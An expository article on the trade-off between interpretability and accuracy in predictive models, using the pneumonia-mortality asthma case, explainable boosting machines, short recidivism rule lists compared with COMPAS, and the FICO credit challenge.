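# The interpretability-accuracy trade-off in predictive models

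## Interpretable predictors, black boxes and where the accuracy gap comes from

A predictive model is a formula that uses the known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as a patient's chance of dying in hospital or the species of a bird in a photograph. A computer fits the formula to past cases and then applies it to new ones. An interpretable predictor is a model whose own calculation a person can read and check, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few measurements. A black box is a model whose calculation is too complicated to read, such as a deep neural network with millions of weights or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) also count a secret formula as a black box, however simple it is, but secrecy is a different problem that can be solved by publishing the formula.

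Black boxes often predict better than interpretable predictors fitted to the same data. The accuracy gap is the interpretable predictor's test error minus the black box's test error on the same task. The gap can also be negative, which means the interpretable predictor was more accurate.

Researchers disagree about whether a positive gap is normal. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity are in conflict. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, rejects that claim for most tables of noisy data. In particle physics, Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson advised in 2018 that with neural networks "generically we should anticipate a trade-off between performance and interpretability", which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) contrasts with Rudin's view. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and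 Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, describe the tension as between interpretability and expressivity, the range of relationships a model can represent. Rudin and colleagues, by contrast, find "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff" when they count the whole process of cleaning data and revising models, in which a readable model exposes mistakes. They grant that extreme brevity nearly always reduces accuracy to some extent. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, present both claims, and Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, still call the matter contentious.

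### Prediction tasks and measures of error

The simplest prediction task starts from a table. Each row is a case, most columns are features (age, blood pressure, number of late payments), and one column holds the outcome, y. The analyst fits a model on some rows, the training set, and measures its test error on other rows, held out as the test set. Training error is a poor guide to performance on new cases, because a flexible enough model can reproduce the training outcomes exactly and still predict new ones badly.

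For a numerical outcome the usual measure is mean squared error: the average of (y − ŷ)², where ŷ is the prediction. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, note that under this measure the best possible prediction is the average outcome among all cases with the same recorded features. Even that prediction has some error, because cases with identical records turn out differently, and no formula can recover information that nobody recorded. R-squared puts the same quantity on a more convenient scale:

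R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of y)

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always predicts the average outcome scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0.

For a yes-or-no outcome, accuracy is the share of test cases that the model labels correctly. It can mislead when one answer is rare. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) uses a dataset of red wines in which 13.6% belong to the positive class, so a rule that always answers "no" is 86.4% accurate but useless. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, avoids this problem. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting half. The always-no rule gets 0.5, and a model that ranks every positive above every negative gets 1. However, easy cases inflate AUC. Rudin and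 colleagues mention a model for fertility clinics whose AUC looked high because the sample contained many obvious cases. Accuracy and AUC both rise as predictions improve, so subtracting the interpretable predictor's score from the black box's keeps the sign of the gap consistent.

### Readable families of model

Sparse logistic regression adds up a few weighted features and turns the total into a probability:

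p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

In a sparse model, k is small, meaning that most of the available features have a weight of zero. Rudin and colleagues give a general method for fitting such a model, which is to minimise the average error on the training rows plus C times a penalty for unreadability, such as the number of features used. The analyst chooses C, and a larger C gives a shorter formula.

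A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight with a curve:

s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

For a yes-or-no outcome, the same conversion turns the total s into a probability. Each curve depends on one feature, so an analyst can plot it. For example, the plot might show that risk falls with age and then levels off, a pattern that a single weight on age cannot represent. A linear formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

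A small decision tree asks a short series of yes-or-no questions and gives one answer for each route through them. If the routes end in regions R₁ to Rₖ, and vᵢ is the answer for region Rᵢ, the formula is

ŷ = v₁·[x in R₁] + v₂·[x in R₂] + … + vₖ·[x in Rₖ]

where each bracket equals 1 when the case falls in that region and 0 otherwise. Trees handle combinations of features naturally, since a second question can depend on the answer to the first. Rudin and colleagues recommend them for categorical data with complex interactions, and GAMs for continuous data whose features interact in pairs at most.

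None of this helps much with a photograph, where a single pixel means nothing. For such inputs a model can first estimate concepts, which are properties that people have names for ("curved beak", "bone spurs"), and then predict the outcome from those estimates alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) writes the whole as f(g(x)), with g for the first step and f for the second. If the second step is linear, it reads

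ŷ = w₀ + w₁ĉ₁ + … + wₖĉₖ, where ĉ = g(x)

Only this last line is readable. The step g that finds the curved beak is usually a neural network, as opaque as any other.

A model from one of these families can still be too large to read. A tree with ten thousand leaves, for example, is a black box in practice. Bell and colleagues report the criticism that the usual division of model types into interpretable and opaque ignores model size.

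### Explanations added after training

Another way to get something readable is to keep the black box and use a separate method to describe what it does. Gambhir and colleagues call this post-hoc interpretability, as opposed to intrinsic interpretability, which comes from the model's design. A partial dependence plot shows the black box's average prediction as one feature varies and the others stay as they are in the data. SHAP divides a single prediction into contributions from each feature. LIME fits a small linear formula to the black box's behaviour around one case.

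Such methods leave the black box's predictions untouched, so on paper they avoid the trade-off altogether. What they put at risk is faithfulness. Rossberg and colleagues point out that some of them work through a stand-in model, which may not match the process it describes. Selbæk and Hammer measured the mismatch. They read each feature's effect off the explanation, added the effects up, and checked how well the total reproduced the black box's own output on unseen rows. Averaged over 13 real datasets and four types of black box, the R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. (LIME's low score is partly a matter of scale: its effects come out too small, and rescaling them raises the figure to 0.76.)

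They also proved that if the features are statistically independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive summary any method could give, and everything it misses is interaction, meaning effects of one feature that depend on another. One-feature plots therefore omit the same interactions an additive model would. The black box still uses those interactions to predict, so it keeps its accuracy, but the plots don't show part of the reason for it. A post-hoc explanation therefore can't replace an interpretable predictor when measuring the accuracy gap, because the gap concerns models whose readable formula makes the prediction.

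### The four terms of the gap

Several different things can make the readable model worse, and they call for different repairs. To separate them, take three levels of error that no amount of data could improve on:

- the lowest error that any formula can reach from the raw input;
- the lowest error that any formula can reach from the chosen concepts or features;
- the lowest error that a formula of the readable kind can reach from those same concepts or features.

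Information loss is the step from the first level to the second. It arises because the chosen concepts leave out something useful in the raw input. Form loss is the step from the second level to the third, and it arises because the readable formula cannot express how the concepts combine. Real models then do somewhat worse than the best of their kind, because the data are limited or the optimisation is poor. That extra is fitting error, and both models have it. Putting the pieces together:

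gap = information loss + form loss + fitting error of the interpretable predictor − fitting error of the black box

The equation is an identity that holds for any measure of error, because the intermediate levels cancel. It assumes that the black box is flexible enough to reach the first level with unlimited data. If it isn't, the black box has its own form loss, which the equation would include in fitting error.

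*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) gives a coarser version for classification, in which interpretability restricts the analyst to a readable subset of the available models. The best model in a subset can never beat the best model in the full set, so the restriction never lowers approximation error, which covers information loss and form loss together. It can raise or lower fitting error, which the paper calls estimation error. With far more training rows than the larger class needs, fitting error nearly vanishes for both classes, and the accuracy gap is the approximation error added by the restriction. With a moderate number of rows, the restriction can lower fitting error by more than it raises approximation error. So if a readable model beats a black box on a fair test, and its concepts are computed from the same input, it must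 have the lower fitting error.

Fitting error can also come from the difficulty of computing a good model. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three groups of conditions, which answers yes if every condition in at least one group holds. Such a rule is easy to read, but under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find a good one in general, even when the data obey such a rule perfectly. An efficient algorithm does exist if the analyst accepts an equivalent formula made of a long list of three-way conditions. This formula is just as accurate but harder to read, since with 20 yes-or-no inputs the list draws on 64,000 possible triples.

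Experiments also show information loss and form loss separately. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained the final step of concept models on the true concept values, so that mistakes in recognising concepts could not affect the results. With a complete set of concepts, accuracy was at least 99.9% on all five datasets. When the researchers removed a large share of the concepts, it fell to between 65.5% and 84.0%, which is information loss. In another test, they kept all the concepts but changed three of the tasks so that the answer depended non-linearly on the concepts. A linear final step then reached between 68.7% and 85.9% accuracy, which is form loss. The sizes of these losses reflect how severely the researchers altered the tasks, so they don't indicate how large the losses are in practice.

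For ordinary tables, Selbæk and Hammer offer a more natural estimate of the gap. On their classification datasets, the black boxes averaged an AUC of 0.917, an additive model with flexible curves 0.900, and a linear model 0.883. All the models used the same columns, so the gap doesn't come from lost information. Replacing straight lines with curves closes half of the 0.034 gap, and Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest to interactions. That is plausible, but the remaining 0.017 also includes the fitting errors of the additive model and the black boxes, and the averages can't separate those errors from the effect of interactions.

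### A worked example

A small artificial task lets one compute every term. Let a, b and c be three independent features, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

y = 2a + ab + c + noise

where the noise has mean zero and variance 1. The interpretable predictor sees only a and b, and its form is additive: a constant, plus a weight times a, plus a weight times b. Curves would add nothing here, because a feature with two values has only two points to join.

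The best formula that uses a, b and c leaves only the noise, so its mean squared error is 1. Without c, the best formula of any form also misses the term c, which has variance 1, so its error is 2 and the information loss is 1.

Now the formula must be additive. When a is +1, raising b from −1 to +1 raises y by 2. When a is −1, the same change lowers y by 2. Averaged over both values of a, b has no effect, so its best weight is zero and the additive formula misses the term ab completely. Its error is 3, and the form loss is 1. Selbæk and Hammer prove more generally that when features are independent with mean zero, no additive formula can capture any part of a product of two of them, whatever shape its curves take. Since y has variance 7, the three errors correspond to R² values of 0.86, 0.71 and 0.57.

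Fitting error enters once the models have to learn from data, say 80 rows. The black box in this example is a lookup table with eight cells, one for each combination of a, b and c, which predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the matching cell. (Eight cells are perfectly readable. The table stands in for a black box because it can represent any function of its inputs, and with 30 such inputs it would need about a billion cells.) A convenient rule gives the extra error of a fitted formula as roughly

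number of parameters × residual variance / number of rows

where the residual variance is the error of the best formula of that kind. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves that the extra error of least squares follows this rule when rows greatly outnumber parameters, whether or not the true relationship is linear. The theorem excludes features with only two values, because a sample could then miss a whole cell, but with 80 rows that happens about once in 5,000 samples.

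The lookup table has eight parameters and scores about 1 + 8 × 1/80 = 1.1. The additive formula has three parameters and scores about 3 + 3 × 3/80 = 3.1. Nearly all of the 2.0 gap comes from information loss and form loss, and the black box is much more accurate.

If the variance of the noise rises to 40 and nothing else changes, the lookup table scores about 40 + 8 × 40/80 = 44.0 and the additive formula about 42 + 3 × 42/80 = 43.6. Information loss and form loss are still 1 each, but the table's fitting error has grown from 0.1 to 4.0, and the formula's only to 1.6. The gap is now −0.4, so the formula is more accurate even though it leaves out c and misrepresents the effect of b. The rule of thumb slightly understates both errors, the table's more than the formula's, so an exact calculation would favour the formula slightly more. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) connects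 the same effect to medical and criminal-justice records, where much of the outcome depends on chance.

The reversal depends on how much data there is. At noise variance 40, the two models are equally accurate with about 97 rows. With 800 rows, the table scores 40.4 and the formula 42.2, so the black box is again more accurate.

### What each remedy removes

Someone who wants to improve a readable model can add the missing concept c, the product ab, or both. The errors below follow from the same rule, with 80 training rows.

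| Model | Parameters | Best possible error, noise 1 | Fitted error, noise 1 | Best possible error, noise 40 | Fitted error, noise 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table on a, b, c | 8 | 1 | 1.10 | 40 | 44.00 |
| Additive in a, b | 3 | 3 | 3.11 | 42 | 43.58 |
| Additive in a, b, c | 4 | 2 | 2.10 | 41 | 43.05 |
| a, b and the product ab | 4 | 2 | 2.10 | 41 | 43.05 |
| a, b, c and the product ab | 5 | 1 | 1.06 | 40 | 42.50 |

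Adding c removes the information loss, and adding ab removes the form loss. Each reduces the test error by the same amount in this example, so an analyst could not tell from the test error alone which one was missing. An analyst who guessed wrong could spend a long time refining curves when the problem was an unmeasured concept. With both terms added, the readable formula predicts better than the lookup table at either noise level, because it can express everything that matters and has fewer parameters to estimate.

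However, someone has to know which product to add. Ten features form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225, and a formula that includes every pair is no longer short. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that adding polynomial terms to linear models raises accuracy but reduces transparency as the number of terms grows rapidly. Choosing the few terms that matter takes knowledge of the subject, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* therefore describes a trade-off between interpretability and specialist labour, which exists even where accuracy is equal.

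All of these figures assume that the test rows come from the same source as the training rows. Suppose the models move to another hospital, where the term ab has a weight of k instead of 1. A formula that learned the old weight perfectly has a squared error of (1 − k)² from that term, and a formula that leaves the term out has k². Leaving it out is therefore better whenever k is below one half, however many training rows there were. Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any non-linear pattern that carries over too weakly to the new setting. They add that linear models have no such advantage when the part that changes is linear. For example, if the weight on a dropped from 2 to 0, both formulas would be wrong by the same amount.

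## Predicting pneumonia deaths with additive curves

In the mid-1990s, a Pittsburgh research team tried to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Hospital treatment cost 18 to 28 times as much as home treatment, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). The team had the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. Clinical experts chose 46 features, such as age, existing diseases, blood tests and chest X-ray findings.

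Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of these patients and tested the models on the other 4,352. The models included a logistic regression with 20 features and nine products of features, and a neural network with about 600 weights. The study measured the death rate among the patients each model predicted to be at lowest risk. Among the 30% at lowest predicted risk, the death rate was under 1.5% for every model. For groups ranging from the lowest-risk 10% to the lowest-risk 60%, the eight death rates stayed within one percentage point of each other, and none differed significantly from that of logistic regression.

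This gap is smaller than the one usually cited. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report that the neural network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on these patients, and that the scores were 0.86 and 0.77 on a second dataset. The 0.02 difference is compatible with the 1997 result. One percentage point is a lot when only 2% of the chosen patients die, and AUC also measures how well a model ranks the sickest patients, which the 1997 test did not.

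The second figure needs more caution. It appears to come from the data in the 2005 paper, with 1,601 training patients and 686 test patients. Besides being more complex, the best network there was trained on related outcomes as well as the one it had to predict, and its training aimed at a measure close to AUC, which was the measure used for the comparison. The logistic regression had neither advantage, and it had to estimate weights for 102 features from those 1,601 patients. The gap of 0.09 is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model.

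### The asthma rule

One of the eight methods produced if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a systolic blood pressure below 60 means high risk. According to Caruana and colleagues, another rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

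Medically this is backwards, but it was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that fewer of them died. The records therefore let a model estimate

P(death | features, the care such patients usually received)

while the decision about admission depends on

P(death | features, sent home)

Both papers from the 1990s state that their data can be used to estimate only the risk of death in hospital, because the database contained no one treated at home. They assume that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital is also very unlikely to die at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. A trial that sent patients home at random would measure the risk of death at home, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it would be unethical, since some severely ill people would miss the hospital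 care they needed.

Testing could not detect the problem because the asthmatic patients in the test set had also gone to intensive care, so a model that treated asthma as protective scored better. In use, the model would have kept asthmatic patients from the care that saved them, and the pattern would no longer have held.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix that, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else the network might have picked up. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and looked safe as a result. The logistic regression had the asthma fault too, as a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and set it to zero. The team decided to go forward only with readable models.

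It is less clear how much credit the rules deserve. Each rule was readable, but the rule sets in the 1997 comparison averaged 204 rules, so someone still had to notice the odd one. Neither 1990s paper prints the asthma rule, and the story depends on the 2015 account by Caruana, who co-wrote the 1997 comparison. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) used the same 14,199 patients to derive a much simpler tool, which sorts patients into five classes by their risk of death within 30 days.

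There was also a case for the network. Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that for a disease as common and expensive as pneumonia, even small gains in accuracy are likely to bring significant improvements in care and cost. That argument works if the test measures the risk that matters for the decision, which the 1990s test did not do for asthmatic patients.

### The 2015 comparison

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues used data on the same patients to fit a generalized additive model and a version that adds a surface, the two-feature equivalent of a curve, for each of a few selected pairs of features. They kept the original split into training and test patients. They also tried a much larger task, predicting who would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. It had 195,901 training patients from 2011 and 2012, 100,823 test patients from 2013, and 3,956 features. About 9%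 of the patients returned.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairwise terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

On pneumonia, the GAM with pairwise interactions is more accurate than the better of the two black boxes, by 0.008. On readmission, logistic regression trails boosted trees by 0.031. Replacing its linear terms with curves closes 87% of that gap, and adding pairwise interactions closes nearly all the rest.

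The table has no row for a neural network. If the old network did beat logistic regression by about 0.02, it would score about 0.86, roughly the same as the GAM with pairs. The pneumonia differences come from a single split of the data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on five random splits and reported averages of 0.853 for a GAM without pairs, 0.848 for boosted trees, 0.845 for a random forest and 0.837 for logistic regression. The standard deviations were between 0.005 and 0.008. The order is the same, but the GAM's lead over boosted trees is too small to support a firm conclusion.

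### How boosted trees draw a curve

The method Caruana and colleagues used is now called the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It builds each curve from many small corrections.

1. Start with the same prediction for everyone. With 10.9% of patients dying, the starting score is about −2.1, which converts to a probability of 0.109.
2. Compute each patient's residual, r = y − p. A patient who died has a residual of 0.89, and a survivor has −0.11.
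3. Fit a small decision tree to the residuals using age alone. It cuts age into a few ranges and assigns each range a correction.
4. Add a small fraction η of that tree to the age curve: f_age ← f_age + η·T(age).
5. Recompute the residuals and do the same for the next feature. After the last feature, go back to the first.
6. Stop when the error on held-out patients no longer falls.

Each tree for age uses only age, so the sum of these trees also depends only on age, and an analyst can plot it as one stepped curve. Ordinary boosted trees can't be plotted this way because a single tree may split on age and then on blood pressure. For pneumonia, Caruana and colleagues repeated the whole fit on 100 resampled sets of patients and averaged the results. The spread across the 100 fits gives each curve error bars.

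After fitting the curves, the algorithm ranks all possible pairs of features by how well they account for the residuals and adds the top k to the model. It chooses k by cross-validation, which means testing each choice on patients left out of the fit. The 46 pneumonia features form 1,035 pairs, and the final model uses ten. Each appears as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the risk.

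Both additions address form loss. The pneumonia model's temperature curve, for example, is low between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher below 36°C and much higher above 40.5°C. The heat maps capture interactions between two features, but not among three. The heat map for age and cancer shows that risk rises with age among patients without cancer, while among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest.

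The logistic regression in the table could already fit more than a straight line, because it used ranges that medical experts had drawn up for each measurement (ages 18–39, 40–54 and so on). When Caruana and colleagues gave their model those ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, most of its lead over logistic regression. So the gain on this task came mainly from learning the range boundaries from the data, and the pairs added little.

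### Other clinical data

Pneumonia may be an easy case for readable models. Chang and colleagues compared models on ten datasets, six of them medical. EBMs without pairwise terms averaged an AUC of 0.866, the same as boosted trees, against 0.855 for random forests and 0.853 for logistic regression. The EBM did clearly worse on one dataset, MIMIC-II, which has 24,508 patients and only 17 features. In predicting deaths in intensive care there, it scored 0.834 and the random forest 0.860. None of the other additive models they tried did noticeably better than the EBM on that dataset, which suggests that interactions between features explain the gap.

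Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 clinical studies in 2019, which contained 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning methods. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the 137 with a high risk, machine learning had a higher AUC by an average of 0.34 on a log-odds scale, equivalent to an increase from 0.75 to 0.81.

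Bias tends to favour the more flexible model. An analyst who tunes models on the test patients, or scores them on the training patients, overestimates the accuracy of a flexible model more than that of a simple one. The 1997 pneumonia study had a leak that favoured the simpler model, because the first selection of features for its logistic regression also used the test patients. The review does not rule out a benefit from black boxes, because it counted single decision trees as machine learning and its margin of error allows a difference of about 0.03 either way at an AUC of 0.75. Every difference in the pneumonia column above would fit inside that margin.

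### What a reader can and can't get from the curves

The whole pneumonia model consists of 46 curves and ten heat maps, few enough for a doctor to look through. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again, along with two more that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk. They suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care. An expert can flatten or redraw any of these curves without changing the rest of the model.

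The readmission model has 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read. Caruana and colleagues instead show the six terms that raise the risk most for each of three patients, and they expect that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. These lists explain individual predictions, but they are much weaker as a safety check because they omit terms that wrongly lower risk, as the asthma term did in the pneumonia model. The roughly 500 pairwise terms in the readmission model also raised AUC by only 0.004, so an analyst who wanted to inspect the model might reasonably leave them out.

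Correlated features cause a different kind of trouble. Suppose two features always have the same value. Then for any function h,

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + h(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − h(x₂)]

When two features are exact copies, additive models can make identical predictions with completely different plots. Real features are rarely exact copies, but a similar problem can arise when they are only related. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) generated data in which the outcome depended directly on three features, then replaced one of the three in the model with a feature that helped to produce it. The typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539. Someone who saw just the second model would have attributed the effect to the wrong feature.

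This also affects the asthma repair, because one of the 46 pneumonia features is the number of existing diseases, including asthma. Flattening the asthma curve therefore doesn't remove asthma from the model. Chronic lung disease may well carry some of the same signal. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be worse, because the curves for correlated features could then absorb the asthma curve's effect, and there would be no asthma plot in which to see it.

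The curves also depend on the fitting method. Chang and colleagues trained several GAMs on records of defendants in Florida, with AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. One showed almost no effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending, and another showed a strong effect. The first model's fitting method updates the most useful feature at each step, so the race curve can stay flat while correlated features account for the signal. A standard EBM updates every feature in turn and spreads the effect across them, which is why Chang and colleagues prefer it for finding bias.

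Sharp steps in a risk curve can also be artifacts of the model. In the MIMIC-II data, the EBM's risk curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues interpret the dips as treatment thresholds, where patients just above the line die less often because they get stronger treatment, much like the asthmatic patients. But when they generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The treatment explanation may therefore be right, but it needs evidence beyond the plot.

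### Curves that change with the region

Heat maps make it hard to say what a single feature does. In a model of hourly bike rentals, the effect of the hour was spread over one curve and seven heat maps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a compromise, the conditionally additive local model (CALM), which gives a feature several curves and a simple condition for choosing between them. The hour gets one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commute, and another for days off, with a single broad peak around midday.

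This would remove the form loss in the earlier worked example, where y contained 2a + ab. The effect of a is 3a when b is +1 and a when b is −1, so two straight lines reproduce the interaction exactly. To find the right conditions, the procedure first trains boosted trees as a black box. It then looks for features whose effect in that model varies a lot from case to case, and searches for splits on other features that make the effect more uniform. It keeps the splits that best help an additive formula imitate the black box. Finally, it fits a curve for each region to the real outcomes and makes predictions without the black box.

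With two levels of conditions, CALMs were more accurate than an EBM without pairs on 11 of 24 datasets and matched it on the other 13. On datasets where boosted trees had beaten the plain GAM, CALMs closed a median of 37% of the gap for numerical outcomes and 31% for yes-or-no outcomes. They needed about eight extra curves, whereas an EBM with pairs used 14 or 15 surfaces. But the EBM with pairs was more accurate than the CALM on 11 datasets and less accurate on only one.

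Which model works better depends on the type of interaction. In an artificial task where the effect of one feature switched depending on the signs of two others, the CALM reached an R² of 0.990 and the GAM with pairs reached 0.711, because pairs can't represent a three-way combination. When the interaction was a smooth product of two functions, the GAM with pairs did slightly better, with an R² of 0.972 compared with 0.958 for the CALM.

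CALMs are hard to read in their own way, because changing one feature can switch the curve used for another. If the temperature curve switches at 6:30 in the morning, moving the hour past that point changes the prediction by more than the hour's curve shows. The plots mark these points with a dotted line and an arrow showing the direction of the hidden jump. Adding levels of conditions increases accuracy but also adds more of these lines. On the bike data, going from two levels to six raised the share of the gap closed from 62% to 85% and roughly doubled the number of interactions a reader has to track.

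## Short rules for recidivism and loan default, and why they can match a black box

The additive model that matched boosted trees on pneumonia deaths has 46 curves and ten heat maps. In criminal justice and lending, researchers have built models that fit on an index card and still predict about as well as their rivals. One of them predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
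2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares this list with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. Rudin lists sex as optional, and without it the list uses only age and prior offences.

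This is weak evidence about complexity, though, because COMPAS is secret but not especially complicated. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that its documentation describes a model people could read if the company published it. The test also favoured the rule list, because an algorithm learned it from Broward County records, while COMPAS is used across the country. Comparisons with machine learning on the same records are more informative. Rudin cites studies in which readable models and standard machine learning were about equally accurate at predicting recidivism, for many definitions of the outcome and many types of crime.

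One readable model from that research is a points system that predicts arrest within three years of release. A person gets up to two points for the number of prior arrests, one for prior arrests under local ordinances, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. A person who is 40 or older at release loses one point.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

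The percentages follow p = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), so this is a sparse logistic regression whose weights are all 1 or −1.

Short models need fewer inputs, which leaves less room for data-entry errors, an advantage that tests on clean data don't measure. Rudin reports that typing errors are common in COMPAS forms and have sometimes changed bail decisions. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

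The secrecy of the COMPAS formula also led to a dispute about race that publishing the formula could have settled. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that a stand-in model can reproduce a score using different features. Race correlates with age and criminal history, so the stand-in could use race even if COMPAS does not.

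### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released a dataset of credit histories for a competition on explaining black boxes. Entrants had to predict who would default on a loan. According to *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), INFORMS's report of a talk by Rudin, they were told to build a black box and then explain it, on the assumption that no readable model could predict as well.

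*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven models on the 23 features, averaging results over ten test folds. The classes are balanced, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 0.789 |
| Neural network, 8 layers | 0.722 | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 0.727 | 0.799 |
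| Support vector machine, linear boundary | 0.720 | 0.795 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.738 | 0.806 |

The additive risk model sorts the features into groups, such as late payments, scores each group with a small model and combines the scores with another small model. It has the highest average, but most of the differences between models are no larger than the variation between folds, about 0.02 or 0.03, so the black boxes have no visible advantage.

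Shorter models did about as well. A GAM with 11 features reached an accuracy of 0.724 and an AUC of 0.791 in cross-validation, and a single decision tree with seven leaves was about 72% accurate. The tree works entirely through interactions between features, which the GAM doesn't use. But a seven-leaf tree can assign at most seven levels of risk, so it may not rank applicants as finely as the GAM despite their similar accuracy.

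Rudin and colleagues suggest that if readable models succeed on data chosen for a competition, they should succeed much more widely. That inference is doubtful because, as they also observe, the data seem to come from an unusually risky group of borrowers whose defaults are hard to predict. By their own theory, described below, such data favour simple models. If defaults were easier to predict, a black box might find more patterns that a simple model misses.

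### Breiman's Occam dilemma

The FICO competition was based on an assumption that goes back at least to Leo Breiman's 2001 paper, where he wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. As examples, he said that linear regression usually predicts less well than a neural network, and he gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. His own random forests predicted better than single trees by combining many of them, but the combined model was unreadable.

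In her 2025 essay on Breiman, Rudin replies that he seems to have counted only two kinds of model as simple, and that each had a defect that readable models can avoid. Linear models miss the shape of some relationships, such as how the risk of reoffending levels off with age, which a GAM can show.

The defect of Breiman's trees was fitting error. His 1984 algorithm, CART, picks one split at a time and later prunes the tree, without ever checking whether a different tree of the same size would be better. The B was therefore a grade for CART, and a better tree might have existed that CART could not find. Newer algorithms look for the best whole model, using the kind of size penalty described earlier. They minimise

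(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules or leaves)

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the arrest rules, solves this problem exactly for rule lists, so no other list built from the same conditions does better on the training data by this measure. GOSDT, a similar algorithm for trees, produced the seven-leaf FICO tree.

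Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), raised a similar objection in a comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. He wrote that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data. His additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that this was an exception. Hoadley's models were readable, though not short, and the FICO data also suggest that readable models can match a black box.

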